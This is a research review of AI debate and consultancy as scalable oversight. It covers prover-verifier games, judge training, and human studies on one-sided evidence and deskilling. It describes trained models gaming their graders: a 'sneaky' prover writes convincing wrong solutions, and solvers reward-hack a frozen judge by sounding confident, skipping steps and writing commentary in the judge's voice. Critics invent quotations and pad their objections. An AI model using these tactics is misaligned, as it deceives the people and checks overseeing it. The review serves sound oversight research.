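Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on both debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time and was overconfident when asked for a probability. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts of both kinds.

A judge can therefore learn to resist a lone advocate if its training includes lone advocates. The researchers did not need a judge trained only on debates, so their results can't show how much the debates contributed. Some of the improvement in consultancy probably came from simply learning that a consultant is wrong half the time, which a judge trained only on debates would have no chance to learn.

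Nor did the threshold that the judge learned stay in place. It sided with the earliest consultants in 36 per cent of sessions and with the fully trained ones in 50 per cent, while its accuracy showed no clear trend. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68 per cent, J was 0.36 throughout, and the acceptance rates follow:

| Consultant | Correct cases accepted | Wrong cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
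| Before training to persuade | 54% | 18% |
| After training to persuade | 68% | 32% |

On this estimate, false acceptance nearly doubled even though the judge was as good as before at telling correct cases from wrong ones. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the judge distrusted the early consultants because it had been trained on arguments by people and GPT-4-Turbo, which were better or at least different. Changes in arguing style cannot shift a debate judge's overall acceptance rate this way, because the judge must accept exactly one of the two sides.

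The choice of advocates for training also matters. Roger warns in *Open consultancy* that a judge may learn to trust an expert completely if the expert is nearly always right. This warning applies to any training set made of an assistant's ordinary answers. Debates avoid the problem because half of their speeches defend a wrong answer.

### Learning from answers written to deceive

A judge in a prover-verifier game practises on unopposed answers from the start. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The judge, called the verifier, is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it one message and is trained to get a yes from the verifier, whether or not yes is correct.

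In one task, a verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks at that spot. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one, and a well-trained verifier answers no. Verifiers trained with this kind of prover still resisted deception when the researchers froze them and optimised the messages directly to convince them. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive, much as Roger feared.

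Anil and colleagues also worked out which versions of the game can teach the verifier to check. The game works best when the verifier must choose its strategy before it sees the question and the prover then adapts to it. In every stable outcome of that version, the prover can convince the verifier of true claims but not false ones. If the prover must choose first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If both choose at once, they can get stuck in an outcome where the verifier ignores the prover. This suggests that a fixed collection of old transcripts may be poor preparation for a debate-trained judge, because the debaters in them weren't adapting to that judge's mistakes.

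The plus sign is an easy case in one respect, because a single pair of coordinates can prove that a plus exists. The tenant's answer about her lease can't be proved this way, because pointing to clause 9 doesn't show that no other clause overrides it. In the complexity analogy, the verifier learns to check an *x*, but nobody supplies the objections *y*.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. It earned rewards for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. A much smaller verifier scored one solution at a time. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds.

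Kirchner and colleagues' verifier read solutions one at a time but learned from comparisons. Its training objective used the difference in score between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, so it had the offset problem described above. They noticed this and added a penalty on the square of each score, which pulls the scores towards zero. In the two-question example, shifting each pair of scores (3 and 1, −1 and −3) to minimise the penalty turns both pairs into 1 and −1. A cut-off at 0 then judges all four answers correctly. This works because training uses equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to each problem. In preliminary experiments, training on the correctness of each solution separately worked about as well.

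The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new provers trained only to deceive, and counted the training steps before an attack succeeded. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth and last round. The study covers only school mathematics with known answers.

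Kirchner and colleagues describe their set-up as closer to consultancy than to debate, since the verifier never sees both sides at once. Their results therefore show that a model can learn to assess unopposed answers, but not that debates would teach it to. Each new verifier started from the same weights as the last, and only the mixture of training solutions changed, so the added robustness must have come from better examples of convincing mistakes. This suggests that training on debates might help too, since the losing side of a debate is usually such an example.

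Skill at catching planted errors also seems to help with catching ordinary ones. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to insert an error into a single step of a mathematics solution and another to detect it. To make sure the errors mattered, they had a third model finish the solution many times from both the original step and the altered one. They kept an altered step only if the third model succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time from the original and never from the altered version.

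During training, the detector's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 77.7 per cent on ProcessBench and from 71.0 to 75.8 per cent on PRM800K. Both collections contain reasoning steps that people have checked. ProcessBench is the cleaner test because Chen and colleagues had prepared the detector with labelled steps from PRM800K before the game began. In both training and testing, the detector judged steps with no opponent present, so the format did not change.

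The game worked better when the two sides were evenly matched. After one round, the model that planted errors was still weaker than the detector, so the researchers set it against the detector's earlier version to produce the next round's training data. Debates may also need evenly matched sides, because a judge that learns only from debates with an obviously weak side has little need to check anything.

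### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with four copies of the same base model. Three would be trained on the same number of labels, and the fourth would be left untrained.

| Judge | Training material | What each label gives |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | – |
| Debate | Two opposing cases with replies | Which side is right |
| Single advocate | One case, for a wrong answer half the time | Whether the answer is right |
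| Bare answer | One answer, wrong half the time | Whether the answer is right |

Experimenters would then test all four judges on new questions, with and without an opponent, at base rates of 50 and 90 per cent. The most important comparison is between the debate judge and the untrained judge on unopposed answers. If the debate judge does better, some of its skill has transferred. If the bare-answer judge does better still, a developer who needs a grader for single answers should use the labels to train it on single answers and skip the debates.

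A label on a debate identifies both a correct answer and a wrong one, while a label on an answer shown alone covers only that answer. A debate also contains much more text. If known answers are scarce, as they would be on the hard questions for which people want debate, the comparison should give both judges the same number of labels. A second comparison with equal amounts of text would show whether any advantage of the debate-trained judge came only from reading more.

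The judge should be able to see the whole problem, so that removing the opponent does not also remove evidence. Mathematics and programming problems can be shown in full, and their answers are easy to label. A task closer to the tenant's lease would give the judge a long document that it can open but does not have time to read closely.

Experimenters could score each judge twice, once with its original cut-off and once with a new cut-off chosen on a few hundred labelled single answers. For the judge in the two-question example, the best cut-off would raise J from 0 to 0.5. A large improvement would mean that the judge can tell good answers from bad and needs only a better cut-off. If J stayed near zero, the judge would have learned a skill that works only in comparisons.

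The wording of the prompt also needs testing. When Kenton and colleagues gave their frozen judge unopposed solutions in their 2026 training experiments, they told it that Alice and Bob were in a debate, that Bob did not appear in the transcript, and that he would win if Alice's answer was incorrect. A debate-trained judge might do well with this prompt and badly with a plain request to grade an answer. A developer could then keep using the debate wording, but the judge would have learned something narrower than how to check an answer.

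The test would have to be larger than most of those described so far. Suppose that one judge is right 70 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each judge needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

independent items. Arnesen and colleagues had 433 test questions and Radhakrishnan had 500, enough by the same formula to detect a difference of about 8 points. Giving every judge the same questions would reduce the number needed, because the judges would agree on many of them. Using several questions about one story would increase it, because those questions are not independent. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different judges, so each kind of training needs several runs.

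Detecting a fall in false acceptance from 60 to 50 per cent takes about 385 wrong answers for each judge. If one answer in ten is wrong, that means collecting about 3,850 answers. The wrong answers should include both honest mistakes and deliberate attempts to deceive. A judge trained on debates has mostly seen wrong answers from advocates assigned to defend them, so it may look for signs of persuasion that honest mistakes lack.

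## Do people who have heard both sides judge one side better afterwards?

Nobody appears to have trained people on debates and then tested whether they judge a lone advocate better than untrained people do. Psychologists have studied parts of the question separately. People who hear one side of a dispute lean towards it even when they know the other side is missing. Hearing objections in advance makes people harder to persuade later, but not necessarily more accurate. People who are used to getting help sometimes do worse when it stops, especially if the help did the work for them.

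### One side of a lawsuit

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of six legal cases. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to employees on the shop floor. Everyone read the same facts. One group, the jurors, also read both sides' arguments and voted. The other students read one side's arguments or neither's, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

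The researchers repeatedly told these students that the jurors had seen both sides. The missing arguments added no facts and were easy to guess. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5. In another experiment, actors delivered the arguments on film for about four minutes a side, and the gap grew from nearly 3 votes to 5.

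Students given one side were also slightly more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide, while the jurors, who had to predict other jurors' votes, gave one 11.1 votes wide. In a later experiment, 60 per cent of students said they would be more confident after seeing both sides. People should respond to more evidence this way, but these students had not.

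The students' bias came mostly from not thinking about the side they hadn't seen. In the last experiment, every student saw one side, but half of them first rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. The gap between the two sets of predictions was 2.7 votes for the students who gave this rating and 7.1 for the rest. On average, those who gave it rated the other side as only slightly weaker, so they had a fair idea of its strength once they considered it.

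Practice on debates might help people judge a lone advocate if it taught them to ask that question. Over the six cases, the jurors gave wider and wider ranges while the other students gave narrower ones, which suggests that repeatedly seeing both sides made the jurors more cautious. But they never received a one-sided case afterwards, so we don't know whether they would have stayed cautious.

The experiments also measured how well students predicted other people's votes, not how well they found the truth. And a judge can estimate the strength of a missing case only if they can roughly imagine it. A student could guess the drugstore's defence from the facts of the case, but the tenant had no way to guess the contents of clause 22.

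### Objections heard in advance

Lumsdaine and Janis came closer to testing a lasting effect in *Resistance to "Counterpropaganda"* (1953). They played people a recorded programme arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and another also discussed the arguments against it. Some listeners later heard a second programme that argued the opposite. Of these, the people who had heard the two-sided version were much more likely to keep their original view.

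In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared this effect to a vaccine. He thought that hearing a weakened form of an argument would prompt people to build defences against the full-strength version. He tested the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. People who had read objections together with refutations of them held on to these beliefs better when someone later attacked the beliefs.

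For a judge, it matters whether the protection covers new arguments. If the tenant remembers clause 22 when she signs her next lease, she may look for a clause about when notice starts to run, but she will miss an unusual rule about deposits unless she has also learned that one clause can override another. Banas and Rains pooled dozens of experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010) and found about as much resistance to new arguments as to ones people had already seen refuted. But Rani, Danry and colleagues write in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) that inoculation often generalises poorly across the many kinds of misinformation, because its designers have to anticipate specific tactics.

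In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues found that the protection faded over the following weeks as people forgot what they had learned, and that a reminder could prolong it.

### Resistance is not accuracy

Lumsdaine, Janis and McGuire measured whether people kept a belief, so their results would look the same if the belief were false. Another of the unquestioned beliefs McGuire tested was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this for healthy people, so a participant McGuire had successfully inoculated would have been better at resisting what is now the correct advice. The encyclopedia article *Resistance to Persuasion* (2022) lists several motives for resisting, including a wish to be right, which would make someone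 a better judge, and a wish to stay consistent with oneself, which would not.

A judge who has heard many debates might also become more suspicious of every answer. The hypothetical judge from earlier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones when she has no opponent to help her.

| Effect of practice | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy at 50% base rate | Accuracy at 90% base rate |
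|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.3 | 65% | 85% |
| More suspicion | 70% | 40% | 0.3 | 65% | 69% |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 75% | 87% |

Both kinds of practice reduce the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers by 20 percentage points. But the judge who has become more suspicious is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and she makes twice as many mistakes as before when the assistant is usually right.

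Researchers disagree about which of these effects inoculation has. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed experiments on online games that teach players the tricks of fake news. Players had mostly become more likely to call any item false. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled a larger set of experiments and found better discrimination without a general rise in suspicion. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but much of this research tests training in spotting manipulative techniques in headlines and posts, and an assistant's honest mistake about a lease contains no such technique.

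Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read arguments for both sides were more cautious. This looks more like suspicion than better judgment, because the caution applied to right and wrong answers alike. It also concerned the same question they had read arguments about, and nobody tested whether it lasted.

### When the help stops

In a debate, the opponent points out flaws, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself. If she gets used to this, she may look less hard when she judges an answer alone. Experiments on other kinds of AI assistance give some idea of the risk.

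Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fractions with or without GPT-5, then removed the model without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the model solved 57 per cent of those problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. This comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, which weak participants could solve with GPT-5. In a second experiment with 585 people, they selected participants using a test taken before the help began. People who had used the model solved 71 per cent of the last problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone, a smaller but still significant gap.

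Most people in the second experiment said they had used the model mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without the model. The groups had done equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the model, so some other difference between them may explain the gap. The experiment took only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show that anyone had lost a skill. Those who used the model for answers may instead have lost the will to work, or missed the practice the others got.

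Other experiments have found no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reviews several of them, including one by Karny and colleagues in which help with a decision task did not change later performance. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had practised with a model did not do reliably better on their own than people who had never used one, but they rated their own success more highly. A judge who had gained only confidence from her debates would be worse off hearing a lone advocate than she was before them.

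The month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues is closer to the question because participants judged claims. In each of three sessions, 67 people rated news items as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then rated new items without it. The chatbot knew the right answers, and it argued against people who were wrong and agreed with people who were right. Ratings improved by 21 points after the discussion. But accuracy on the new items was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first.

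Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points from each session to the next, while accuracy on real items barely changed. Over the month, false acceptance rose by about 26 points and J fell by nearly 0.3. People became less suspicious, perhaps because they learned that agreeing with a fluent source is safe, as Roger warned judges might.

However, every participant used the chatbot, so boredom could have caused the same decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, fell by only 7 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done worse at the start of a session too. Tiredness, or a brief dependence on the chatbot that wore off between sessions, fits the results better.

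Explanations that address the other side may improve people's later decisions more. In an experiment with 628 people, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared explanations that only justified the model's choice with explanations of why that choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. The second kind does roughly what a good rebuttal does. People who had read it made better decisions on their own afterwards than people who had read the first.

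This is the most encouraging result for debate, because the two groups differed in whether they heard about the alternative. The result is limited because the task was recommending exercises and the test came straight after the help. The researchers compared two kinds of explanation, so the result does not show that the better one taught people more than practising alone would have.

### Doctors and the polyp detector

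The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced a system for marking possible polyps on the screen. The clinics used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers counted how often doctors working without it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

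The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real decline within three months would be worrying. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that the system alone was responsible. Nobody had randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it, and the patients changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the system switched on.

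Those extra examinations give another reason for doubt. With the system on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they found before it was introduced. In earlier trials, such systems had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in their comparison groups had also been losing skill. A simpler possibility is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that busier doctors looked less carefully. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and a few other patient differences, but they had no data on how long each examination lasted.

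*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used a similar system, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the system | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
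| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between doctors, but not between patients, the less experienced group did about as well after the system was removed as before it was introduced. Their odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.34. For the experienced doctors, the figure was 0.93, with a margin from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure calculated in the same way, 0.70, lies outside both ranges, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice and older patients, who are more likely to have polyps. Either difference could hide some loss of skill. Three of these doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

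The Polish doctors knew the system would be back within days, whereas the Norwegians had to manage without it, which might explain some of the difference. A person who reads an assistant's answer with no second model to check it is more like the Norwegians.

A polyp detector and a debate opponent both point to something a person might have missed. But the doctor only has to look at the marked spot, while a debate judge has to weigh an objection against a reply. Debate may therefore keep the judge practised at weighing arguments while she gets worse at finding flaws herself. None of these experiments measures the two skills separately, and a judge without an opponent needs both.

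### What practice should be compared with

Trattner defines two quantities that are easy to confuse. The "tool-removal cost" is how much accuracy a person loses when help is unavailable, compared with the same person's accuracy when it is available. The "epistemic transfer effect" compares people with different histories on new claims, some time later and without help:

ETE = average accuracy after practice *c* − average accuracy after practice *k*.

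For a debate judge, *c* is practice on debates, and *k* might be no practice or practice on single answers. An invented example shows why both comparisons are needed:

| Practice | Accuracy with an opponent | Accuracy without one | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Debates | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| Single answers | 82% | 74% | 8 points |

Practice on debates raises accuracy without an opponent by 6 points here, but the same time spent on single answers would have raised it by 10. Neither effect is visible in the drop in accuracy when the opponent is removed, because that drop is 16 points with or without debate practice. The experiments that compare debate with consultancy measure something like this drop.

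### Practice among debate judges

The participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues had the best chance to learn, since they got feedback after every session. Two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the top half of judges were right at least 90 per cent of the time. They may have improved with practice, but they may also have been talented or had easier questions.

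Some evidence suggests that the judges learned a shared rule. The researchers had not told them to punish lies heavily, but they usually decided against any debater caught in an obvious one. The rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody exposing the lie. In consultancy, judges had to do that themselves, and they said consultancies felt considerably harder because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something. Many of the mistakes judges made in debates, such as stopping after the first round, would also be easy to train away, but learning to wait for an opponent's reply does not help when there is no opponent.

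Michael and colleagues released their data, so somebody could check whether judges assessed consultancies more accurately after judging more debates. The answer would be imprecise, because participants judged only about eight debates each on average. If the consultancies with human advocates were split into two groups of 48 by the judge's debate experience, the comparison would reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 25 percentage points or more.

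A new experiment could randomly assign people to practise on debates, single advocates or neither, then give them all the same unopposed answers to judge a few weeks later. If each group needs about 1,250 verdicts, as in the proposed test of model judges, it would need 63 people judging 20 answers each, or somewhat more people because verdicts from the same person tend to be similar.

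## What happens when answers are trained to satisfy a judge that hears no opponent?

Developers have usually trained assistants extensively to give answers that people or other models approve of. In experiments, this training first makes answers more accurate and then makes the wrong ones harder to catch. Training a critic alongside the assistant can delay the second stage, but so far only with careful tuning and on problems with a definite answer.

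Suppose the people who graded the assistant during training checked its answers as the tenant did, by opening the clause an answer cited and comparing the dates. They would have marked down false quotations and wrong dates, so the assistant would have learned to avoid both. They would not have marked down an answer for overlooking clause 22. Training would already have removed most of the errors that the tenant's checks could catch, but not the ones they miss.

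Simple filtering already has this effect. The hypothetical judge from earlier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones when she hears no opponent. If an assistant is right 60 per cent of the time and a developer throws away every answer she rejects, 69 per cent of the remaining answers are correct. (If she heard an opponent, it would be 87 per cent.) If she judges the remaining answers again in the same way, she accepts all of them, so her J on those answers is zero and her second approval adds no information about which are correct.

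Unlike filtering, training teaches the assistant to write new answers that pass. Researchers call it reward hacking when the assistant earns higher scores by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

### Training against a judge that never changes

The most detailed measurements come from the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve problems like those in a school mathematics competition. The judge, a smaller frozen model, could solve about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

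The researchers rewarded the solver in three ways. In the first, there was no critic, and the reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that favoured the solution. In the second, a critic objected before the vote and earned the share of the votes that the solver lost. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single model played both roles and learned from both. In the third, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. The first two methods used the known answers only to monitor training.

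To follow the judge's performance, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient mentioned earlier, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and TN the wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of these and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.77. Later it accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, and its MCC drops to 0.29. The solver's average reward has risen from 0.66 to 0.92, although it still solves only 70 problems. Kenton and colleagues used a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

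### Two points at the peak, and more afterwards

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Training on the judge's approval gives a score of 72.63, and training on the truth gives 77.30, a gap of 4.67 points. With the critic, the score is 74.74, which closes 2.11 points of the gap, or about 45 per cent.

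That percentage is uncertain because the researchers trained only one solver on known answers, compared with three with the judge alone and four with a critic. If that one run had peaked a point higher, the critic would have closed 37 per cent of the gap, and if it had peaked a point lower, 57 per cent. The researchers put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87 per cent, but concede that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

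The later part of training matters more. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to find each peak in accuracy. A developer without known answers sees only the judge's approval, which is still rising when accuracy begins to fall, and so can't tell when to stop. With the critic, stopping late did little harm.

All of these accuracies are for the solver's first solution, before any objection. A user who received only the solution would therefore benefit from the critic without seeing its objections, as Irving and colleagues hoped. She would receive more correct answers but might be no better at identifying the wrong ones. The researchers measured the judge's MCC when it could see the critic's objections, so the MCC does not show how well the judge would have assessed the same solutions without them.

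Training on approval could improve accuracy even without a critic. In one test, the researchers instructed the solver to hide a mistake and reach a wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower than before, but it soon learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak. At that stage, solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than hiding an error.

### Shorter checks by the same judge

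When the judge worked alone, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. The judge had not been altered, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. The solver had learned to write very confidently, skip steps, and sometimes claim that the problem itself was faulty. It had also learned to include commentary in the voice of the judge or the critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all by 60 per cent.

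One of the problems shows the kind of error that the judge missed. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that in each case letter 9 would arrive and be typed first.

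But letter 9 may already be typed, or it may arrive during the afternoon, after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be missing from it, which gives *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding these up for every set of remaining letters gives 704. The judge went through the solver's argument step by step, repeated its assumption about letter 9, and approved the answer.

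An opponent could have exposed the mistake by asking what happens if letter 9 arrives at three o'clock. In a run with a critic, the solver made a similar mistake about the smallest value of an algebraic expression. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no permitted numbers produce the solver's value, and the judge ruled against the solver.

The judge's weaknesses also carried over from problem to problem. The solver did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones when the reward came from known answers, but the gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. The researchers suggest this is because a way of winning over the judge works on almost any problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. If so, a grader's weakness on a small part of the training material could affect an assistant's answers well beyond it, though the experiment covers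 only mathematics.

### An opponent in name only

The comparison does not quite show what happens when the instructions mention no opponent. As described earlier, the lone judge's instructions mentioned an absent opponent called Bob. The solver's instructions, printed in the appendix, warn that Bob will examine its reasoning for any error or omission. The appendix gives no separate version for the runs without a critic, so the solver apparently received the same warning in those runs.

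The judge's MCC fell even though the judge was told that somebody would like to object, so these warnings evidently can't replace an actual objection. They may have slowed the decline, but the size of that effect is unknown because nobody trained a solver against the same judge when it was simply asked to grade the answer. The tenant had no such warning and might be worse off than this judge.

### When an opponent did not help

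Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's objections to make it useful. In early runs without a word limit, the objections grew until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. The researchers now think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something constrains them. They capped objections at 50, 100 or 150 words, with similar results, but some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

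The critic did not become more honest either. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for doing so. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, and also to complain about ambiguous wording, which seldom won a majority of votes.

Kenton and colleagues gave the full reward to whichever of two solutions the judge preferred, and the solver hacked this judge faster than the one that read a single solution. On the QuALITY stories, most of the benefit of debate came from having two cases to compare, but there the experimenters made sure that one of the cases was right. Here both solutions came from the same solver, so both could be wrong, and the judge still had to reward one of them. It often chose on grounds other than correctness,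 and the comparison only trained the solver more efficiently to satisfy the judge on those grounds.

In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. A likely reason is that the solver can learn what a fixed critic misses, just as it learns what a fixed judge misses.

Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak, but preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its assessment to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. Its MCC then stayed highest with an objection and a reply, was lower with an objection alone, and was lowest with neither. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic.

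The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both the critic and the solver, but the extra turn did not make the exchange more civil or more truthful. The weakened judge was easy to bluff, and the critic often invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with accusations and text in capital letters.

In a further experiment, the researchers used the known answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The critic could therefore learn more than it could convey to the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict, and in either case a more knowledgeable critic would not have solved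 the problem.

### Arguments that suit one judge

Lone advocates, called consultants, also learned unhelpful habits in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues. By the end of training, they were quoting 70 per cent fewer words than at the start, while debaters were quoting 96 per cent more. The consultants' drop was barely statistically significant because the amount they quoted varied so much between speeches. In their second speech, 98 per cent of the quoted material had already appeared in the first.

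The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but no more accurate as the consultants improved. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent's well-supported case makes an unsupported one look weak. Without that contrast, a consultant can persuade the judge as well by repeating a claim as by proving it.

They then showed the speeches to a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Versions of the debater that won more often with the first judge nearly always won more often with the second too, and the correlation between the two sets of win rates was 0.98. For consultants, it was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned what pleased one particular judge, while the debaters learned to be convincing more generally.

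The contrast may be smaller than the two correlations suggest, because the consultants' win rates varied less during training (from 36 to 50 per cent) than the debaters' (from 31 to 67 per cent). The same amount of random variation lowers a correlation more when the values lie closer together. Still, the shrinking use of quotations also supports the contrast, and a correlation of 0.51 is low enough that the first judge's peculiarities could explain much of the variation in win rates.

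### Choosing the best of many answers

Because training is expensive, researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group working on AI safety, imitated it by selection in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the probability that each solution was correct. They then calculated what would happen if the solver drew *n* solutions from the pool and kept the one the judge liked best. If the pool contains *N* solutions, the one ranked *r* from the bottom wins with probability

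(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite answer has a 2 per cent chance of being selected with one draw and an 18 per cent chance with ten. Increasing the number of draws, *n*, therefore serves as a substitute for more training.

Without a critic, selecting answers for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On programming problems, it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose. Adding a critique from a model with ordinary instructions reversed that decline. Selecting the critiques that most damaged the solution, the kind a critic would learn to write in training, made almost no further difference.

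Replies to the critique raised accuracy further on the puzzles and programs but lowered it on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. On the proofs, letting the solver think longer worked better than a debate. The main analysis used only 28 questions, so these differences between tasks may not hold in a larger sample.

The untrained critic's success seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that such critics did not help. The difference may lie in the method. Selection works on one question at a time, so the solver has no chance to discover a trick that gets past an unchanging critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation. The real training runs were preliminary, but their results deserve more weight in predicting what happens in real training.

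A follow-up beneath the post found that much of the benefit came from averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques. The average depends less than a single score does on whether one critic happened to find the flaw.

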